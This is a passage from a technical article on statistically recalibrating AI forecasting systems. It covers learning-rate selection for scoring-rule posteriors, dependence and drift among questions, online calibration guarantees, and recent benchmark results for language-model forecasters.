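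The right slope depends on how much information the forecasters share. Two runs of the same language model draw on the same training data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. A slope of 2 would usually be too high for them. An evaluator can estimate the slope by fitting it to the pool's forecasts on resolved questions, rather than to each member's.

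## How certain should the posterior be about its own correction?

A scoring-rule posterior gives a corrected forecast and a range of plausible corrections. A 95% interval for the slope has correct coverage if it contains the best slope, θ*, in 95% of repeated samples. Correct coverage neither implies nor requires calibrated forecasts, because coverage describes only the interval.

The best single slope by log score turned one system's 60% forecasts into 53%, although 70% of those events happened. The corrected forecast would still be 17 points too low even if the posterior's intervals contained the best slope in exactly 95% of samples. Conversely, a single pooled failure rate is calibrated at its best value, but its interval can be several times too narrow if the test prompts are near-copies of each other. Neither interval measures uncertainty about a single event's probability.

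### Two widths that need not agree

Let θ̂ be the candidate with the lowest summed score in the sample, and let H be the curvature (second derivative) of the expected score at θ*. When the number of questions n is large, the posterior is approximately normal around θ̂, with variance 1/(wHn).

The distance between θ̂ and θ* in repeated samples depends on something else. Let G be the derivative of the summed score at θ*. Its mean is zero and its variance is about nV, where V is the long-run variance of the gradient and includes any correlation between questions. The derivative is zero at θ̂ and changes at a rate of about nH, so

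0 ≈ G + nH(θ̂ − θ*), which gives θ̂ − θ* ≈ −G/(nH).

The sampling variance of θ̂ is therefore V/(H²n). The two variances are equal when

w = H/V.

The posterior variance and the sampling variance of θ̂ both shrink in proportion to 1/n, so more data will not correct a mismatch between them. If w differs from H/V, a nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(H/(wV)) true standard errors on either side of θ̂, whatever the sample size.

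If one candidate is true and the questions are independent, H equals V under the log score, and ordinary updating with w = 1 gives a posterior of the right width. Otherwise, the right learning rate w depends on both the data and the score. The table uses the system that gives 70% and 95% to events that all happen 90% of the time, and corrects its forecasts with only a slope.

| Score | H | V | Matching w | Coverage of a 95% interval with w = 1 |
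|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 86% |
| Brier | 0.0057 | 0.0011 | 5.2 | nearly 100% |

Leaving w at 1 makes the log-score interval about a quarter too narrow and the Brier interval 2.3 times too wide.

### Forty events asked ten times each

Suppose an AI system gives an 80% probability to each of 400 questions, and 280 of them resolve yes. An evaluator uses the log score to estimate the corrected probability p, with the log-odds of p as the parameter. Each question's gradient is p − Y, and H is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 70%. If the questions are independent, V is also 0.21. With w = 1, the 95% interval for p runs from 65% to 74%, so the system looks clearly overconfident.

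Now suppose the 400 questions are really 40 events, each asked ten times in different words, so that all ten versions resolve the same way. The ten gradients for an event are identical, and their sum has a variance of 100 × 0.21. Dividing by ten questions gives V = 2.1, which is ten times H. The matching learning rate is therefore 0.1, and

(p²⁸⁰ (1 − p)¹²⁰)^0.1 = p²⁸ (1 − p)¹².

This is exactly the likelihood for 28 events out of 40. The interval now runs from 54% to 82%, so 80% remains plausible. A calibrated forecaster who gave an 80% probability to each of 40 independent events would see 28 or fewer of them happen about 9% of the time. With w = 1, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true frequency in only 46% of samples.

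The evaluator could get the same result by deleting nine of the ten versions. A learning rate is more useful when the errors on related questions are only partly correlated. If the errors on any two questions about the same event have correlation ρ, then V is (1 + 9ρ) times H. With ρ = 0.5, the learning rate is 0.18 and the 400 questions count as 73 independent ones.

### Estimating the right width

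In practice, evaluators have to estimate H and V. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, 2017) describes a method that gives each observation a random weight, finds the candidate with the best weighted score, and repeats. In large samples, these candidates scatter around θ̂ with variance V/(H²n). Setting the posterior variance equal to this gives w = H/V when there is one parameter. An evaluator can also calculate w directly from estimates of H and V at θ̂, although the paper found these estimates noisy and somewhat biased in small samples.

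Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, target coverage directly. They resample the observed data with replacement, compute a posterior interval from each new sample, and count how many contain θ̂, which stands in for the unknown θ*. If fewer than 95% do, they lower w and try again. In one example, they used a simplified likelihood that treated all pairs of observations from a correlated process as independent, and the algorithm returned w = 0.015. The adjusted posterior matched the exact one for the mean of the process and was slightly too wide for its variance.

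Both methods assume independent observations. An evaluator who reweights or resamples the 400 questions individually would get a learning rate near 1, which doesn't correct for the dependence between questions about the same event. The evaluator has to reweight or resample whole events instead, which gives a learning rate of about 0.1.

Matching coverage is slow because it requires a new posterior for every resampled data set and every trial value of w. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) instead reweights one set of posterior draws and reruns the sampler only when too few draws carry most of the weight. The paper also extends the method to groups, each with its own parameter and learning rate, and adds a step that stabilizes the estimates for small groups. This could suit an evaluator who fits a separate correction for each topic. The paper's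 argument for the method is heuristic and doesn't guarantee coverage.

### One learning rate for two parameters

With several parameters, H and V are matrices. The posterior covariance is H⁻¹/(wn), and the sampling covariance is H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the *sandwich covariance*. A single w can make them equal only if V is a multiple of H.

Platt scaling shows how this can fail. Suppose a calibrated system answers ten questions about each event, giving 70% to five and 30% to the other five, and the errors on any two questions about the same event have a correlation of 1/3. A surprise that makes all ten outcomes more likely has a large effect on the fitted intercept because the errors add up, but it largely cancels out of the slope, which depends on the difference between the 70% and 30% questions. V is 4 times H for the intercept and two thirds of H for the slope. The required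 w is therefore 0.25 for the intercept and 1.5 for the slope.

Any single value of w is a compromise. Lyddon and colleagues equate the total information in the two distributions, measured by the trace (tr, the sum of the diagonal entries) of the inverse covariance matrix. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, instead chooses the w that brings the posterior closest to a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance. One version measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and gives w = d / tr(VH⁻¹), where d is the number of parameters. An unweighted version gives w = tr(H)/tr(V), which is never larger than the value from Lyddon and colleagues. All three rules agree for a single parameter.

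The table applies these rules to the Platt scaling example, using large-sample approximations and the true H and V.

| Rule | w | Coverage for the intercept | Coverage for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 1 | 67% | 98% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 0.77 | 74% | 99% |
| Onizuka, Kullback–Leibler version | 0.43 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Onizuka, unweighted version | 0.38 | 89% | over 99.9% |
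| Syring and Martin, joint 95% region | 0.37 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Matching the intercept alone | 0.25 | 95% | over 99.9% |

An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether the system overstates every probability should match the intercept and accept a far too wide interval for the slope. Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, accept the same kind of trade-off, writing that "we have to choose which battles we want to win". The coverage level can matter too. Onizuka points out that, on the same data, matching 95% regions may give a different learning rate, and so a different posterior, from matching 80% regions.

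### How the methods compare

In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin (2020) tested four methods on simulated data. Two were the coverage-matching and information-matching methods described above. A third, by Holmes and Walker, sets the learning rate so that an update's expected information gain equals what it would be if the model were true. The fourth, Grünwald and van Ommen's *SafeBayes*, is meant to find a learning rate small enough for the posterior to concentrate on the best candidate when the model is wrong. SafeBayes updates on the observations in order and scores the posterior's individual candidates on each observation before updating on it. It picks the learning rate w between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest total log score.

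The simplest test was to estimate the mean of normal data using a model that assumed the wrong variance. The ideal w in this case is the assumed variance divided by the true variance. All four methods did well when the assumed variance was slightly wrong. As the error grew, coverage fell quickly for SafeBayes and the Holmes–Walker method but stayed near 95% for the other two. In a regression where the noise depended strongly on one of the inputs, only coverage matching reached 95% coverage.

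Tuning the learning rate changes the posterior's width, but it cannot make a misspecified model estimate the right quantity. In another test, Wu and Martin used a misspecified logistic regression to estimate the smallest improvement on a medical measure that patients notice. When the misspecification was severe, all four methods for choosing the learning rate had poor coverage. Even when it was milder, coverage got worse as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong threshold. They then dropped the logistic model and scored each threshold by how often it misclassified patients. With this score, which targeted the right threshold, coverage matching reached 95% at every sample size, though SafeBayes chose learning rates that were too large.

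These results favour coverage matching, which was designed to give trustworthy intervals, when that is the aim. SafeBayes was designed to restore concentration and good prediction. However, Wu and Martin note that nobody has formally proved that coverage matching gives valid intervals.

### A posterior that corrects its own width

Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, a paper they revised in March 2026, avoid tuning w by changing the loss. Let ḡ(θ) be the average gradient of the score at θ, and let W(θ) estimate the long-run variance of the gradient. With one parameter, their posterior is proportional to

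π(θ) × W(θ)^(−1/2) × exp(−n ḡ(θ)² / (2W(θ))).

Near θ̂, the average gradient is about H(θ − θ̂) and W is about V. The exponent is therefore about −nH²(θ − θ̂)²/(2V), which gives a normal distribution with the correct variance, V/(H²n), while the learning rate stays at 1. The matrix version reproduces the whole sandwich covariance, so it would give the right posterior width for both the intercept and the slope in the Platt scaling example.

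Frazier and colleagues simulated 1,000 regressions with 100 observations each, in which the noise grew with two of the inputs. Ordinary 95% intervals for those two coefficients contained the true value 87% of the time, and intervals from the new posterior contained it 96% to 97% of the time. When the noise was constant, both methods had about 95% coverage. In another test, 10% of the observations came from a contaminating distribution. A posterior based on an outlier-resistant loss with a tuned learning rate had 83% coverage, and the new posterior had 94% with the same loss.

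The method requires W to allow for dependence, so in the 40-event example the evaluator has to add up the gradients within each event before estimating their variance. The posterior also favours regions where the gradient and its variance are both close to zero, even if they are far from the best candidate. Under the Brier score, this happens at very steep slopes, because the corrected forecasts barely change as the slope increases. Frazier and colleagues therefore require a prior that gives little weight to regions where W is nearly zero.

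The new posterior is not coherent in the sense of Bissiri and colleagues, but neither is an ordinary scoring-rule update if the evaluator re-estimates w after each batch.

### Learning the learning rate from data

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, put a prior on w and update it using held-out data. They offer two versions:

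- For prediction, they score the forecast of each held-out outcome separately and add up the log scores.
- For estimating the parameter, they use the probability that the posterior predictive gives to all the held-out outcomes together.

The second version evaluates each candidate on all the outcomes together. With many held-out outcomes, their joint probability becomes proportional to the posterior density at the candidate with the best expected log score. That density is low if the posterior is narrow and in the wrong place, or if it is too wide.

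This is similar to matching coverage, but not the same. With one parameter, the log score and a flat prior, the density at θ* is highest when w = 1/(nH(θ̂ − θ*)²). This value equals H/V only if the squared distance between θ̂ and θ* equals its average over repeated samples. If θ̂ is unusually close to θ*, the method gives a larger w.

Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, choose w with a proper scoring rule for the estimate itself. The score adds the squared error of the posterior mean to a penalty for intervals that are wide or miss the true value. If a normal model is correct, the expected score is lowest at w = 1. Computing the score requires the true value of the estimated quantity, here the best slope, which an evaluator never observes. A slope fitted to a much larger set of resolved questions could be used instead.

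Checking whether a model can reproduce the observed data may reveal nothing about w. In *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, Le (2026) studies a rule that simulates data from the fitted model and picks the smallest w at which the real data do not look unusual. For a normal linear regression with known variance and a flat prior, Le proves that the check gives the same result at every w. With unknown variance and a standard uninformative prior, the result depends on the sample size, the number of coefficients and w, but not on the data. The data therefore cannot affect which w the rule picks. In simulations with 80 observations, it always picked the smallest available value, 0.1. The resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from w = 1 or from held-out data.

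Le's exact results don't hold with informative priors or for other kinds of model. But a similar check that looked only at the overall frequency would fail to distinguish the two learning rates in the 40-event example, since the fitted frequency is about 70% at both.

### Why the forecasts hardly change

Lowering w from 1 to 0.1 triples the width of the interval in the 40-event example but barely changes the forecast. With a uniform prior on p, the posterior predictive probability for a new question falls from 69.9% to 69.0%.

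The example illustrates the general result of McLatchie and colleagues that w hardly affects the forecast once the posterior has concentrated. As the sample grows, the difference between the posterior predictive and the forecast of θ̂ alone shrinks to zero, uniformly over w in a fixed positive range. The proof requires the posterior to concentrate around θ*, θ̂ to approach θ*, and nearby candidates to give similar forecasts, but no candidate has to be true. The result covers scoring-rule posteriors as well as ordinary ones. The learning rate may even shrink towards zero, provided nw still grows without limit.

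Choosing w by predictive accuracy is therefore unreliable. McLatchie and colleagues tried it on normally distributed data with cross-validation, which forecasts each observation from all the others and scores the forecasts. In small samples, the best-scoring w was usually zero, which ignores the data, or infinite, which ignores the prior. Lee and colleagues reply that they keep the training sample fixed while the held-out sample grows, so evidence about w can accumulate. That makes w easier to estimate, but it doesn't increase w's effect on the forecasts when the training sample is large.

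For the same reason, tuning w can't correct miscalibration. McLatchie and colleagues mention a proposal that does change the forecasts, by also raising each candidate's probabilities to the power w. For a yes-or-no event, this multiplies the log-odds by w after rescaling, so it is another slope correction and has the same limits as the others.

### When only a few questions have resolved

With few questions, the learning rate affects the forecast because it determines how far the data can move the posterior from the prior. Suppose a system gives a 70% probability to every event in a new topic, and only 40% of them happen. The evaluator starts with a Beta(7, 3) prior, which has a mean of 70% and carries the weight of ten questions. Each event again appears as ten versions of the same question.

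| Events resolved | Questions resolved | Corrected forecast, w = 1 | Corrected forecast, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 45% | 60% |
| 40 | 400 | 41% | 46% |
| 400 | 4,000 | 40% | 41% |

After five events, the choice of learning rate w moves the forecast by 15 percentage points. Two of the five events happened, and if 70% were the correct probability, two or fewer would happen about 16% of the time. The evidence against 70% is therefore weak, and the smaller correction is more reasonable. By 400 events, the two learning rates give almost the same forecast.

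A very large learning rate w is most dangerous in small samples. If events happen 40% of the time, there is an 8% chance that none of the first five will happen. The best-scoring forecast in that sample is 0%, which receives an infinite penalty under the log score the first time an event happens. Any finite w leaves the prior some influence and keeps the forecast above zero. The corrected forecast after those five non-events would be 47% with w = 0.1 and 12% with w = 1.

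## What remains if the AI system and its questions keep changing?

A scoring-rule posterior settles on a best correction only if each correction's average score converges as more questions resolve. With an AI forecaster, this condition can fail in several ways.

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), most providers leave a model's weights unchanged after release, but they can still edit the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. One reported prompt for Anthropic's Claude included the January 2025 presidential inauguration, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. Switching to a new model version changes the system far more.

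Search tools change too, and in tests on past questions their results can contain hints of what happened later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of before December 2018, and the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only later. A correction fitted to forecasts made with such hints may not suit forecasts made without them.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that each question in a live test expires when it resolves. The organisers therefore have to keep adding new ones, which changes the mix of questions. A correction fitted to the earlier mix may not work on the new one. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one learned correction did well on questions like those used to fit it, but did worse than the model's raw probabilities when it was fitted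 on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a shift between the tasks used for fitting and those in deployment raised the error of a pretrained model's failure forecasts in nine of ten runs.

Some questions also resolve early. A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and 10% in another resolved early. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions about the coming year, and 30% of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. After three months, 75 questions have resolved, all of them yes, and a correction fitted to those answers would push every forecast towards 100%. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the evaluator could by now have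 confirmed any possible answer, which in this example means waiting the full year.

Finally, a forecast can influence the event it predicts. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes an agent who acts exactly when the forecast probability of their acting is below 50%. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points, whatever correction the evaluator applies.

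### Dependence is not the same as change

Ten rewordings of a question about one event provide less evidence than questions about ten separate events, but they do not change the long-run average score of each correction. The average is also stable for a system that is overconfident every summer and too cautious every winter, provided the data cover many years.

If the model is replaced, however, the average score depends on when the evaluator stops counting. Suppose events that the old version gave an 80% chance happened 65% of the time, while those that the new version gives the same chance happen 90% of the time. An evaluator pools 200 such questions from each version and fits one correction. The pooled frequency is 77.5%, which is 12.5 points too high for the old version and 12.5 points too low for the new one.

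| Correction of an 80% forecast | Brier score, old version | Brier score, new version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Pooled: 77.5% | 0.243 | 0.106 | 0.174 |
| Separate: 65% and 90% | 0.228 | 0.090 | 0.159 |

Pooling barely improves the forecasts on average, and it makes the new version's forecasts worse than no correction would. The posterior does not show this. With the log score, w = 1 and a uniform prior, its 95% interval runs from 73% to 81% and contains neither true frequency.

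If both versions stayed in use and each kept answering half the questions, the average would be stable and 77.5% would be calibrated over the two versions together. If the provider retires the old version, the pooled frequency drifts slowly towards 90%, coming within two points only once the new version has answered 2,300 questions. An evaluator who knows the date of the change should fit the versions separately, perhaps centring the new version's prior on the old correction.

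### A bound that holds for any outcomes

One guarantee holds without a stable average or any data-generating process. An evaluator starts with N fixed corrections that have equal prior weights, and forecasts each question in advance with the posterior predictive based on the Brier score and a learning rate w of at most 1/2. Whatever the outcomes, the evaluator's total Brier score exceeds that of the best correction by at most (ln N)/w.

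*Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2011) states this result for a general class of scores. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) credits the result to Kivinen and Warmuth in 1999. The proof has two steps.

The first is concavity. For an outcome y, the function exp(−w(p − y)²) has the second derivative

2w (2w(p − y)² − 1) exp(−w(p − y)²).

Since (p − y)² is at most 1, this is never positive when w ≤ 1/2, so the function is concave in p. A concave function of an average is at least the average of the function. Write vᵢ for the posterior weight of correction i just before question t, pᵢ for its forecast and p̄ for the weighted average forecast. Then

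exp(−w(p̄ − y)²) ≥ Σᵢ vᵢ exp(−w(pᵢ − y)²).

The second step is a telescoping sum. Let Sᵢ(t) be the summed score of correction i after t questions, and let

Z(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−w Sᵢ(t)), with Z(0) = 1.

This is the normalizing constant of the posterior. Each weight vᵢ equals exp(−w Sᵢ(t − 1)) / (N Z(t − 1)), so the right-hand side of the inequality is exactly Z(t)/Z(t − 1). Taking logarithms gives

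(p̄ − y)² ≤ (ln Z(t − 1) − ln Z(t)) / w.

When the evaluator adds this up over T questions, every intermediate term cancels, and the total score is at most −ln Z(T)/w. But Z(T) is at least as large as any single term in it, so Z(T) ≥ exp(−w Sᵢ(T))/N for every correction i. Therefore

total score ≤ Sᵢ(T) + (ln N)/w.

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives essentially this argument. If the corrections have unequal prior weights, ln N becomes the natural logarithm of one over the prior weight of correction i.

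For ten corrections and w = 1/2, the total excess is at most about 4.6, or 0.0115 per question over 400 questions and 0.0005 over 10,000. Under the log score the same proof works for any w up to 1, so ordinary Bayesian updating has an excess of at most ln N. An evaluator could apply it to 441 Platt scaling maps, from a grid of 21 slopes and 21 intercepts, and the total log score would be at most 6.1 points worse than that of the best map on the grid.

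In an earlier example, the Brier posterior for a slope needed a learning rate w of 5.2 to give intervals of the right width, more than ten times what this proof allows. An evaluator may therefore want one learning rate for the forecasts and another for the intervals. *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) gives a different rule for combining the forecasts, which allows w up to 2 and cuts the excess for ten corrections to 1.2, but the combined forecast is no longer the plain weighted average.

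The proof also assumes that each question resolves before the next forecast, but forecasting questions overlap. If up to 50 are open at once, the evaluator can run 50 separate copies of the update, each handling one question at a time, but the bound is then 50 times as large, or 230. Always forecasting 50% scores only 100 on 400 questions, so the guarantee is useless to that evaluator.

The bound still holds when forecasts influence events, but it is less informative. It compares the evaluator's score with the scores other corrections would have received on the outcomes that occurred. If the evaluator had announced a different correction, people might have acted differently and the outcomes might have changed.

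### Low excess loss, bad calibration

The bound limits how much accuracy the evaluator loses relative to the class, but it doesn't make the forecasts calibrated. If the class contains only one correction, the evaluator loses no accuracy relative to it, however miscalibrated that correction is.

A rich class doesn't help if the world changes. Suppose 200 events in a row fail to happen and the next 200 all happen. An evaluator starts with a uniform prior over all constant forecasts and updates with the log score and w = 1. The forecast follows the running frequency, so it falls towards zero and then climbs back to 50%. The total log score is 280, compared with 277 for the best constant forecast, which is 50%. This is an excellent result by the standard of the bound, even though the forecasts averaged 17% and half of the events happened.

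Even the best Platt scaling map can be miscalibrated when the AI system and its questions stay the same. In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, Gupta and Ramdas (2023) therefore add a different kind of method to Platt scaling to guarantee calibration.

### Calibration without a stable process

The standard way to study calibration without assumptions is a game. In each round, a forecaster states a probability and an adversary chooses the outcome, both knowing everything that happened in earlier rounds. An adversary who can predict the forecast can prevent ordinary calibration by making the event happen exactly when the forecast is 50% or less. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can overcome this by randomizing. For example, the forecaster might toss a coin to choose between 30% and 60%, and the adversary has to choose the outcome without seeing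 the result. With suitable randomization, the forecasts become calibrated in the long run against every adversary.

This guarantee takes time and information to achieve, and is somewhat impractical. The calibration error is the gap between the number of events forecast and the number that happened at each stated probability, added up over those probabilities and divided by the number of questions T. Foster and Vohra's bound on this error shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many questions. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) improved the exponent slightly, which lowers the factor from eight to 7.8.

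The method also ignores everything the AI system knows. When Gupta and Ramdas ran one such algorithm on historical rain data, it ended up forecasting roughly the average frequency of rain. A randomized forecast protects against people who react to forecasts, but only if they act before they see it, and most warnings are meant to be seen before people act.

Forecasters do not need to randomize under a more lenient measure of calibration. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) describe a deterministic method by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues whose T forecasts could always be made perfectly calibrated by moving them a total of at most 2√T + 1. Ji and Gu prove that no method can guarantee a total that grows more slowly than √T. In their proof, an adversary makes events more likely when past forecasts have been too low, so a forecaster who tries to offset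 old errors makes new ones.

To keep the AI system's information, Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, start from its forecasts. Their simplest procedure replaces each stated probability with the frequency of events on earlier occasions when the system stated the same value. If 70% events have happened 40% of the time so far, the next 70% becomes 40%. They call the result *calibeating*, because the new forecasts beat the old Brier score by the old forecasts' miscalibration, apart from an error that vanishes. With k distinct stated values, the error per question is at most

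(k/T)(ln(T/k) + 1).

The error comes from using the frequency so far in place of the final frequency. For the i-th question at a given stated value, this adds at most 1/i to the total error, so n questions at that value add at most roughly log n.

This procedure uses the stated probability only as a label, so the evaluator can add other labels. In the example with two versions, a single label for "80%" gives a running frequency that ends at 77.5%. Separate labels for "80%, old version" and "80%, new version" give 65% and 90%, but adding labels increases k.

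Scoring-rule updating can give the same guarantee. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibeating Made Simple* that an evaluator can calibeat by taking any method with low excess loss and running a separate copy for each stated value. They use exponentially weighted online optimization as one such method, and it is equivalent to the posterior predictive over all constant forecasts. Keeping a separate posterior over constants for each stated value therefore calibeats, but a posterior over Platt scaling maps is not guaranteed to.

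Forecasts that calibeat another forecaster can still be miscalibrated. Foster and Hart add randomization to fix this, and Chen and colleagues improve the rates for yes-or-no events. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that forecasts calibrated under the Brier score are calibrated under every bounded proper score, but that calibeating a forecaster under the Brier score doesn't guarantee calibeating it under another one.

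Gupta and Ramdas combine these ideas with Platt scaling. Their base method updates the slope and intercept after every outcome. For stated probabilities between 1% and 99%, they show that one of the two algorithms they consider has a total log score at most 22B ln(BT) above that of the best fixed slope and intercept, where T is the number of questions and B limits the size of the slope and intercept together. With B = 2 and 400 questions, the bound is 294, which is more than the total score of 277 from forecasting 50% every time. The bound therefore becomes informative only with far more data.

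They then sort the resulting forecasts into bins of width ε and either track the past frequency in each bin or randomize within it. The randomized version has an expected calibration error of at most

ε/2 + 2/(ε√T)

for any outcomes. The best choice of ε makes this 2T^(−1/4), which reaches 10 percentage points after 160,000 questions.

The table gives the per-question size of several guarantees. The first two rows concern accuracy, and the last two concern calibration, by different measures.

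| Guarantee | 400 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Brier score over the best of ten corrections, w = 1/2 | 0.012 | 0.0005 |
| Excess Brier score in calibeating, ten stated values | 0.117 | 0.008 |
| Distance from calibrated forecasts, deterministic method | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Calibration error, randomized online Platt scaling | 0.45 | 0.20 |

These are worst cases, and performance on real data can be much better. Gupta and Ramdas tested their methods on four public data sets, which they sorted to create drift. In one, they ordered about 12,000 bank customers roughly by age and trained a classifier on the first 1,000. Updating the Platt scaling map after every outcome gave lower calibration error than fitting it once. Tracking frequencies in bins gave the lowest error, although it has no calibration guarantee. On these data sets, refitting ordinary Platt scaling to all past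 data at regular intervals did almost as well as updating after every outcome, but it did much worse in some simulations with drift. None of the tests involved a language model.

*PRISM* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses change in a system that uses language models to forecast armed conflict from news. Besides a simple recalibration, the system produces a set of possible answers whose size adapts over time. These sets contained the true answer 90.8% of the time, against a target of 90%. They held 1.38 answers on average, and a set containing both "yes" and "no" is always right but uninformative.

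### Forgetting old outcomes

An evaluator who suspects gradual or unannounced change can let old outcomes fade. A common way, described in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025), is to raise the old posterior to a power γ between 0 and 1 before each update:

new weight of θ ∝ (old weight of θ)^γ × exp(−w × latest score of θ).

An outcome from k questions ago then counts γ^k times as much as the latest one. With γ = 0.99, all past outcomes together never count for more than 100 new ones. In *Online Bayesian changepoint detection for network Poisson processes with community structure* (2024), a similar discount made the estimates respond much faster to a change.

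The drawback is permanent noise, because the posterior never accumulates more than a fixed amount of data. The table uses the earlier example, in which 200 questions from the old version are followed by a new version whose 80% forecasts come true 90% of the time.

| Method | New questions until the average estimate is within 2 points of 90% | Typical chance error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 2,300 | shrinks to zero |
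| γ = 0.99 | 240 | 2.1 points |
| γ = 0.95 | 50 | 4.8 points |

Restarting at the date of the change beats all three once a few hundred new questions have resolved, but the evaluator has to know the date. The right γ depends on how often the system changes, which may not be clear from past data.

A simulation in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) uses another form of forgetting, which mixes some of the original prior back into the posterior at each step so that no candidate's weight becomes too small to recover. Suppose the evaluator uses the Brier score with w = 1/2, and the old version answered 2,000 questions. Without forgetting, the 90% candidate needs about 2,000 new questions to match the 65% candidate's weight. If each step mixes in 1% of a prior that gives the 90% candidate a weight of one tenth, it needs at most about 220.

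Updating that forgets older evidence can also have a guarantee that holds whatever the outcomes are. The evaluator treats every sequence of corrections with at most C switches as a candidate and applies the earlier bound. With ten corrections, 400 questions and at most one switch, there are 35,920 sequences, so the excess over the best one is at most 21, compared with 4.6 for a single fixed correction. György and colleagues describe algorithms that avoid listing all the sequences, and note that for scores like these the unavoidable excess for T questions grows in proportion to (C + 1) ln T.

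In the example with two versions, switching from 65% to 90% halfway through 400 questions lowers the total Brier score by 6.25 points compared with using 77.5% throughout. The guarantee for switching is 16.4 points looser than the guarantee for a fixed correction, which is more than the reduction, so it isn't worth having at that sample size. The two amounts are equal at about 1,200 questions.

Discounting old data worsens the bias from questions that resolve early. Most recently asked questions that have already resolved did so because the event happened quickly, and discounting gives those answers the most weight. An evaluator who discounts should therefore date each question by its deadline and leave it out of the update until that deadline has passed.

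## Does recalibration improve the forecasts of current language models?

Recalibration improved the forecasts of most language models that researchers tested without showing them market prices. It did little for models whose forecasts were already calibrated or anchored to a market price. Corrections carried over from other questions or systems sometimes made forecasts worse. The newest models in these tests were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the strongest models of late 2026 may respond differently.

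### How accurate AI forecasters are in late 2026

On ForecastBench, the main public benchmark, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and generates the rest from data series such as stock prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the top-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time.

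The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation to later questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasting services, but the age of the baseline is still a weakness.

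A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place on August 20 in a separate Metaculus contest that summer.

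Some of this accuracy comes from other forecasters. ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, compared the entries with that price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the unchanged price would have, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. This doesn't overturn the finding of parity, because the superforecasters saw market prices too, but it affects how much recalibration can achieve.

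### Platt scaling on 1,614 questions

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, asked seven language models to give probabilities for questions on Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They fitted a Platt scaling map for each model on 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025. They tested the maps on 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training data ended.

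The table shows four of the seven models, then three cases where the same method failed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across bins of forecasts.

| Model and questions | Brier score, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 → 0.129 | 0.104 → 0.034 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 → 0.139 | 0.119 → 0.051 |
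| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 → 0.142 | 0.111 → 0.079 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 → 0.151 | 0.164 → 0.094 |
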